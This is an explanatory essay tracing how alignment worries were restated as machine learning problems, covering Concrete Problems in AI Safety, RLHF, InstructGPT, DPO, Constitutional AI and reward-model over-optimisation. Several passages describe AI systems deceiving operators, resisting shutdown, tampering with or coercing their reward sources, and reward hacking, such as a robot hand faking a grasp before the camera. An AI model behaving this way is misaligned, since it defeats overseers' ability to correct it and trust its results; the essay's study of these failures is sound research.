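# How alignment problems were recast to fit machine learning tools, and what came of each recasting

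## What it means to recast a safety problem, and the tools that were available

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Many of its central questions concern systems far more capable than any that existed when researchers first asked them, so they had little to experiment on. One response, common since about 2014, has been to recast a problem, meaning to restate it so that an available method, dataset or benchmark applies.

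The original problem is the safety question researchers set out to answer. For example, a powerful machine with a single task might destroy things left out of its instructions. Nobody could test this on a powerful machine in 2016, but a researcher could simulate a room with a block to move and some vases in the way, train an agent to move the block, and count the broken vases. The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researcher cares about. A low count may or may not be evidence about how powerful machines would behave.

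### The worries before 2016

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the worries to a wide audience with the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, built a research programme on them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, started from the observation that an agent can pursue nearly any goal better with more resources. A very capable system would therefore have reason to take resources that people are using, even if nobody had given it a desire for power. It would also have reason to deceive its operators and resist changes to its code, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goal if they rewrote that goal or switched the machine off.

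Specifying the goal was another problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a superintelligent system that, when given the task of curing cancer, steals resources, spreads laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but nobody knows how to write the last part in a form a machine can use. Teaching by example can fail too. If the training examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, they also fit the rule that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a system that learned this rule might build smiling animatronic dolls. Making the system clever enough to work out what its designers meant would not help either, because it could understand their intent without acting on it, just as humans understand that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception.

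Academic computer scientists shared some of these concerns and put them in plainer terms. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a document behind an open letter with over 8,000 signatures, used a standard textbook's example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible and has an action that empties its container, it will dump and clean up the same dirt over and over. They expected that sophisticated agents would try to manipulate or take over their reward signals, and that avoiding shutdown would be a natural subgoal for a system that chooses whichever actions best complete its task. Their many recommendations included experiments on simple systems that display such subgoals.

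Those experiments were hard to design. A program cannot mislead its operators without some model of what they believe, and the image classifiers and game players of 2014 had none. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that correcting a system of the time meant shutting it down and editing its source code. There was therefore no resistance to measure. They thought most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system would be difficult or impossible to begin without a working design for one.

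They also doubted that tests could settle the question. In an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, an evolutionary search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that emits a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant, and a more capable system could find strategies even further from what its designers had tested.

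MIRI took a theoretical approach. Its "shutdown problem", for instance, is to find a set of preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Researchers could work on this with pencil and paper, but there was no obvious way to work on it with a neural network.

### The tools

Machine learning researchers, meanwhile, had methods that worked and were improving quickly. The most familiar was supervised learning, in which engineers give a model many inputs with the right answers attached and adjust it until its outputs match. The model is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple units that each take a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and pass it through a fixed function. Training changes the weights, and a unit's output for a particular input is called its activation. For example, developers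 train a speech recogniser on recordings with transcripts and score it by the fraction of words it gets wrong. A benchmark is a task or dataset that many groups use with the same scoring rule, so that they can compare their methods on a single number.

Gradient descent does the adjusting. A loss function L measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For each weight w, calculus gives the rate at which L would change if w changed slightly, and the algorithm moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

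w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. Nothing confines this procedure to weights. A researcher can freeze them, take the derivative with respect to the input x instead, and change the input so that the loss goes up:

x ← x + η · ∂L/∂x

A few such steps on a photograph can produce an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model get it wrong. If the researcher instead changes the image to make one unit as active as possible, the result is a picture of what that unit responds to.

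In reinforcement learning, an agent observes an environment, acts, and receives a number, but isn't told which action was correct. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or estimates how much reward each action will bring. Researchers developed these methods largely on games, such as those for the Atari console, because games have scores, run quickly on a computer, and can be lost without harm. OpenAI, then a new research laboratory, distributed a collection of such environments called Gym.

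An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. An encoder turns the input x into the code, a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂, and gradient descent reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖². If the code has fewer numbers than the input, or if a penalty keeps most of its entries at zero, the network can reconstruct the data well only by finding a concise description of it. Training needs no labels, and the data can be the activations of another network as well as images or text.

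### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley connected safety concerns to the tools of machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of AI systems. The researchers deliberately left out superintelligence. They argued that accidents could be discussed productively without it, and that extreme scenarios tended to produce imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) announced the paper in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in machine learning research.

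In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei placed the paper between a scattered technical literature and the work of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. He found their work thought-provoking but too far from systems anyone could build, and called his disagreement with them "tactical". He wanted an empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher guesses that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has only part of the problem, and tries again.

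"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process the fault lies. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, which covers side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but take too many resources to evaluate often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be fine and the fault may arise during learning, through dangerous exploration or through training data that do not resemble what the system encounters in use.

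| Problem | Original worry | Machine learning form | A first experiment the authors proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | A powerful system with one goal destroys whatever the goal leaves out | Train an agent to finish a task without disturbing its surroundings, and without a separate penalty for every possible disturbance | Move a block past vases, with a new random layout each time |
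| Avoiding reward hacking | An agent seizes its reward signal, or coerces the people who supply it | Build rewards that an agent cannot maximise by an unintended route | Environments in which an agent can distort its own perceptions |
| Scalable oversight | People can neither state everything they want nor check everything a capable system does | Learn a good policy when the true reward is rarely visible | Simple control tasks with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, then Atari games |
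| Safe exploration | An autonomous system makes an irreversible mistake while still learning | Learn about an environment without taking catastrophic actions | A suite of toy environments with varied pitfalls that a careful agent could foresee |
| Robustness to distributional shift | A system that passed its tests behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw | Perform reasonably on data unlike the training data, and detect when performance is poor | A speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech |

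The rows differ in how closely the restated problem matches the original worry. In the interview, Amodei said that many of the long-term risks look like instances of these problems, especially side effects and reward hacking, in an extremely powerful system. Safe exploration needed little restating, because roboticists were already losing helicopters to unsafe exploration.

Scalable oversight changed the most. Amodei and colleagues described a user who could judge an office-cleaning robot well after a few hours of inspection but had no time to do so for every training example. The robot would have to learn to use quicker signals, such as visible dirt, and learn when to trust them. Soares and Fallenstein had also worried about questions that the operators could not answer at all, and about systems that would mislead the operators. The 2016 experiments, in which the true reward is an Atari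 score, involve neither problem.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward while failing at what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues illustrated it with the cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no messes, or make more messes if rewarded for cleaning them up. In practice, some agents of the time had already found glitches that let them win video games.

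One could take each case as a blunder by a careless designer, with nothing to study beyond the blunder. The authors disagreed, because the same few causes kept turning up:

- The agent sees only part of its environment, so the designer rewards what it perceives in place of what is true.
- A complicated system offers more bugs to exploit, as any large program does.
- Rewards for abstract concepts may depend on a neural network that has learned the concept, and adversarial examples can fool such a network.
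- A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it under pressure, a pattern economists know as Goodhart's law. A robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses may pour the bleach down the drain.
- Some measures feed on themselves. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks and become more popular still.
- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it. Researchers call this wireheading. Where the device is a person, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

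Wireheading is almost the same as the original worry, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes it as a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid. The other causes of reward hacking could be studied with the experiments possible in 2016. The paper's suggested remedies include making the reward function an agent itself, which searches for situations that the first agent rates highly and a human rates poorly. The paper also suggests trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that set off an alarm when an agent exploits them, but concedes that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid them.

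### Reception and the four questions

The restatement appealed to readers whom the original had put off. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and vocal sceptic of long-term AI risk, said of the authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said that sceptics had mostly objected to vagueness, and that these were problems a person could sit down and write a paper on. MIRI called the agenda "very promising" in its newsletter. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy as a guide to how tractable the risks were, and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. Later lists of research problems include Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues' *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026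 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

All of this rested on the premise that future general AI will plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning systems. MIRI, which started its own machine learning agenda in 2016, stated this premise openly in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Amodei said he hoped that work on present problems would shed light on later ones. We can check that hope against what happened by asking four questions about each recasting.

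1. What did the restated problem leave out? In the room with the vases, the experimenter already knows which objects matter. In the world at large nobody has the list.
2. Did results carry back when researchers restored the omitted part? Amodei and colleagues set a standard of this kind themselves, asking that a method for avoiding side effects should eventually transfer to "totally new applications".
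3. Did anyone use the results on the original problem? A method can pass every test its inventors devise and still play no part in making a real system safer.
4. Would the work have happened without a safety motive? Amodei and colleagues remarked that learning from scarce rewards would be useful whatever its bearing on safety, and that a speech recogniser with accurate confidence would have obvious practical value.

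People who agree on the answer to the fourth question may still disagree about how much it matters. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) reports Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps substantially with today's problems. Soares and Fallenstein had looked for nearly the opposite, problems that ordinary AI research might never solve. If other researchers would have produced a result anyway, safety researchers deserve less credit for it, but the result is just as useful.

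A case can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A method for learning from scarce human feedback might omit every task that people cannot judge and still improve the behavior of the systems companies deploy. A toy environment might show a failure clearly enough for everyone to understand it, without yielding a method that anyone uses. A no to the second question can still be informative, because if a method breaks when researchers put the missing part back, they have learned where the difficulty was.

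## Human values recast as a reward learned from pairwise choices

Soares and Fallenstein used curing cancer without doing anything bad as their example of a goal that nobody can write down, but much smaller goals raise the same difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A reward function for either task has to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows the formula. A rough approximation invites reward hacking. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, connected this problem with the concerns in Bostrom's book and in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

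Researchers already had ways to avoid writing a reward formula. If a person can perform the task, an agent can copy the person's actions, or an algorithm can work out a reward function that would explain them. Neither method helps with behaviour that people cannot perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person could also watch the agent and reward it directly, but agents of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and someone would have had to watch all of it.

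The recasting relied on people's ability to recognise good behaviour, which they often have even when they can neither describe nor perform that behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent learns to maximise the network's output instead of a hand-written reward. This turns the question of what people value into an ordinary supervised learning problem, which is to find the numbers, attached to moments of behaviour, that best explain the choices people made.

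Other researchers had been training agents on human comparisons since at least 2011, without any particular concern about powerful AI. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. The earlier systems mostly handled simple tasks and relied on hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to show that the approach worked with deep networks on difficult tasks, at an affordable price.

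### The algorithm

The method uses two networks, a policy and a reward model r̂ that maps an observation o and an action a to a number.

1. Collect clips. The policy, which acts at random to begin with, plays the game or moves the robot, and the software cuts its behaviour into segments one to two seconds long.
2. Ask for comparisons. A person sees two segments and marks one as better, calls them equal, or says that they are impossible to compare. The software discards pairs of the last kind and stores the rest.
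3. Fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Train the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's output as the reward.
5. Repeat with clips from the improved policy.

In practice the steps run side by side, so the policy keeps learning while people label its recent behaviour.

Step 3 needs a rule that turns rewards into predicted choices. Write R₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ for the sum over the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

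P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Chess players know a version of it as the Elo rating system, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. The loss compares the predictions with what people chose:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are ½.

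For example, suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then P(1 ≻ 2) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and gradient descent moves the two totals a little further apart. If the person chooses the second clip, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and gradient descent moves the totals closer together by a larger step. If people shown many such pairs choose the first clip 73% of the time, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss, because a wider gap would increase the loss on pairs where they chose the second clip by more than it reduced the loss on the rest.

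The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, so comparisons can show that one clip is better than another but not that either is good. The researchers therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

The formula implies that a person will almost never choose the worse clip when the gap in reward between two clips is very large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that one response in ten was random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the data and averaged their outputs. They showed people the pairs of clips on which these models disagreed most, though on some tasks this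 worked worse than picking pairs at random.

The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In a later project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as raters got used to the improving output (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

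### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the function from the agent, then used it at the end to measure how much reward the agent had earned. They compared three agents: one trained on choices by people, one trained on choices by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and one trained on the true reward itself.

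Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. The researchers also removed signals that might have revealed the task to the agent. For example, many simulations restart when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from the restart alone that it should stay upright.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one. The paper's explanation is that the reward model gives credit to whatever usually comes before success, which makes learning easier. For Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the human judges had been told to prefer clips in which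 the robot was standing upright.

Seven Atari games were harder. The contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and results varied:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons from the program brought the agent level with the true reward or close to it.
- On Seaquest and Q*bert, the program's comparisons eventually gave a similar result, but more slowly. With human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.
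- On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent improved a good deal but never caught up.
- On the driving game Enduro, human judges produced a better player than the game's own score did. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns a point, but the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. The evidence is fairly thin, because each result with human judges comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five runs.

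The experiments refuted the objection that human judgement was too expensive for deep reinforcement learning. The judges saw less than 1% of what the agents did, and the most demanding experiments took about five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, the labour for an Atari game cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

Tasks with a known score are convenient for experiments, but they leave out the original problem, which is that no score exists. The researchers therefore tried three behaviours that had no known score, and judged these themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. A two-legged robot used 800 comparisons to learn to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro used about 1,300 to learn to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*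 (2017), which announced the work, compares the backflip with a clumsier one produced by a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing by hand. These demonstrations are closer to the original problem than the Atari scores are, although the only measure of success was whether the videos looked right.

### Early failures

The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent often did badly, because the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy behaviour and captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

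In another failure, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping. The judges saw a flat image and could not tell the difference. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

The two failures have different remedies. Fresh comparisons corrected the Pong agent because anyone could see that its volleys were pointless. More comparisons would only have reinforced the false grasp, because the people making them mistook it for a real one. The white lines worked because the researchers already knew what a real grasp was. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for work that the researchers can't judge either.

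### A first step towards something else

Paul Christiano, who led the project, had been writing about the approach since 2015. He has said he expected the simple version to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of a capable system's actions and because a system could behave well until it was too late for anyone to correct it. He was more interested in extensions such as amplification, in which people judge difficult work with the help of AI systems, and debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

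Those extensions all need a system that can learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong once it worked. He set out to show first that it was practical. He considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

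The next step was language, because people explain and argue in words. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. An early attempt in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, aiming to move on from human feedback to debate. He built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019.

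### Language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It can write by predicting one token after another. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts such a model to a purpose. In the 2017 scheme, the model becomes the policy, the text it responds to becomes the observation, and its response replaces the clip. People soon called the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

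Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights. Labellers saw four possible responses and picked the best. The researchers added a term to the reward that has stayed in use since:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and ρ the model as it was at the start. The second term penalizes the model for giving a response a much higher probability than the original model did. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely has its reward reduced by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. The logarithm, averaged over responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without the penalty, the model drifts into incoherent text that scores well but is unlike anything the reward model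 was trained on.

The method worked with very little data on simple matters of style. After training on 5,000 human choices, the new model wrote cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

Summarising was less successful. From 60,000 choices, the model learned to copy. Its summaries consisted of whole sentences from the original text 98% of the time for news articles and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these extracts to summaries written by people, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit. They liked a program that simply returned the first three sentences even better.

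One advantage of copying was that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 29 accurate for the news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 19 and 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. However, they did not believe that labellers preferred extracts to good summaries. Labellers could work faster by just checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source. The reward model learned from what the labellers did, which differed somewhat from what the researchers had asked them to do.

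In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but was trained towards the lowest possible rating. Because labellers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

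### Better summaries

The same group tried again with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They worked in batches to check quality between rounds, gave the labellers detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves, so there was little room to improve the labellers' agreement.

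People compared each model's summary of a post with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human feedback, but only 43% of the time when it came from a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries and longer ones contain more. After the researchers corrected for this, people still preferred the summaries of their 6.7-billion-weight model about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

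This was the first strong evidence that training a model on human comparisons could produce better text than training it to imitate human writing. It does not show that comparisons are the better use of money, because the labels took thousands of hours and the researchers could not afford to put the same effort into writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. They also found that training too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse, a problem known as over-optimisation.

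### InstructGPT

Researchers extended the method from summaries to general assistants in 2022. GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to an instruction with more instructions of the same kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the gap between predicting web text and following a user's wishes as a case of misalignment, and set out to close it for the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending.

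OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT in three stages. First, the contractors wrote good responses to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking was an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 of them. A reward model with 6 billion weights was trained to predict these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, the researchers trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty.

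Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples of good behaviour. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced toxic text about a quarter less often than GPT-3 when the prompt asked the model to be respectful, but no less often without that request, and it showed no improvement on tests of bias. A good part of the gain in preference came from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated written examples, and training on the comparisons added more.

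The procedure also took little computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. Its developers had told labellers to reward humility, and suspected that the labellers had rewarded hedging instead, which the model then learned.

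Ouyang and colleagues were explicit about how far they had narrowed "human values". The model had learned the preferences of about 40 people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons. These people followed instructions the researchers had written. The prompts came from customers on a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, so many people the model would affect had no say. The labellers also put helpfulness first during training, and the finished model usually followed even harmful instructions.

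They deliberately accepted another limit by working on existing models, which meant they were "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". In return, they could see what worked and what did not. They argued that the same technique would be a component of several proposals for supervising stronger systems, as Christiano had intended.

Companies adopted the method quickly. In 2023, Casper and colleagues described RLHF as the main way to fine-tune large language models before release, citing OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as examples. Safety researchers have argued ever since about whether their work on it hastened the development of dangerous AI.

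### Later variants

RLHF requires developers to train a reward model, keep it in memory beside the policy, and tune a reinforcement learning algorithm that can become unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning but kept the human comparisons. The method, usually called DPO, depends on algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out.

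For a given reward r and penalty β, the best possible policy has a known form:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

It takes the original model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula is of no direct use for generating text. But one can solve it for the reward:

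r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the language model can compute. If people preferred response w to response l, the loss for that comparison is

loss = − log σ( β log( π(w|x) / ρ(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / ρ(l|x) ) )

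where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the function that turns a reward gap into a probability. A gap of 1 still gives 73%. Gradient descent on this loss makes preferred responses more likely, and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original model.

For example, when β is 0.1, a gap of 1 means the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Spread over a 200-token response, that is a change of about 5% per token.

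With almost no tuning, DPO performed as well as existing forms of RLHF or better. That made preference training available to groups without the engineers to run reinforcement learning. It remained unclear how policies trained with DPO compare on unfamiliar prompts with those trained against an explicit reward model, and whether over-optimisation still occurs in another form. DPO also changes only how a model is fitted to human judgements, so any problems with the judgements themselves remain.

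Another variant, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), trained an assistant to be harmless by having a language model, rather than people, judge harm. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticised and revised its own responses using these principles, then chose which of two responses better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

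One motive was to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, which was part of Christiano's plan. More immediately, the researchers wanted an assistant that explained its objections, because the company's earlier one had often dodged sensitive questions. They also wanted the principles to be open to inspection, and to be able to change them without collecting new labels. The list puts some of the values back into writing, but in ordinary language, which a model in 2022 could interpret, unlike a robot in 2016. People still have to check whether the model interprets the words as intended.

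For some tasks, developers can compute the reward with a program instead of relying on a judge. The program can compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers, recommends reinforcement learning for mathematical problems and word puzzles. For creative writing, where objective measures are hard to define, it suggests a reward that may involve human feedback or expert evaluation. Developers who use checkable answers are again writing the reward function by hand, and they again risk reward hacking, since code can pass a set of tests and still be wrong.

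### Practice in 2026

The leading laboratories now combine these sources of reward. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, describes training the model toward the values in a published constitution after the initial text-prediction stage. The company also still pays crowd workers to choose between responses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for the generation before the current Gemini 4, lists human preference data alongside example instructions and data for reinforcement learning. OpenAI credits the improved alignment of GPT-6 Astra to several changes, including the make-up of the initial training text and the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. These descriptions are too brief to show how much human comparisons matter relative to the rest of the training.

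## What preference learning revealed and what it left unsolved

RLHF got language models to follow ordinary instructions without anyone having to define what following an instruction means. The original problem also included systems more capable than the people supervising them.

Preference learning uses a rater's choice as a proxy for whether a response is good, and a reward model's score as a proxy for the rater's choice. Either proxy can fail without the other failing, and the two failures need different remedies.

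### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation had already made some of OpenAI's summaries worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens and how bad it gets. They used a neural network in place of human raters, who would have cost too much because the effects are small and many measurements were needed.

This "gold" reward model came from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by comparing the two responses in each pair. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, then trained a language model to score well with a proxy. The experiment defined a response's true quality as its score from the gold model, so the researchers could check the quality of any response with almost no effort.

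They improved the responses with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured how far the results had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

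The proxy score kept climbing as d grew, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score R, which starts at zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how much the gold score gains from optimisation and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where it is 1.25. At d = 5 it is back to zero, and beyond that the responses are worse than the original model's. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

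Larger reward models and more labels helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

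They also considered a simple explanation for the fall, which is that the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise. Selecting responses with high proxy scores would then partly select for lucky noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy score brings on average this much extra gold score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, the figure is half a point. It is never negative, so noise of this kind would slow the improvement but not reverse it. The gold score did fall, so either the noise had some other form or the reward models had systematic errors that training exploited.

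Removing the reward model, as DPO does, does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made the problem worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pointed out that earlier work had mostly taken the reward model as given. Its theory treats the amount of preference data and the distance the model moves in training as separate budgets, so it can address how far a given set of comparisons justifies moving the model.

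Developers can manage over-optimisation by collecting more comparisons, training larger reward models and stopping optimisation early enough. All three bring the reward model's score closer to the rater's choice. In Gao's experiment the rater was right by definition, so the experiment did not test what happens when the rater is mistaken.

### When raters are wrong

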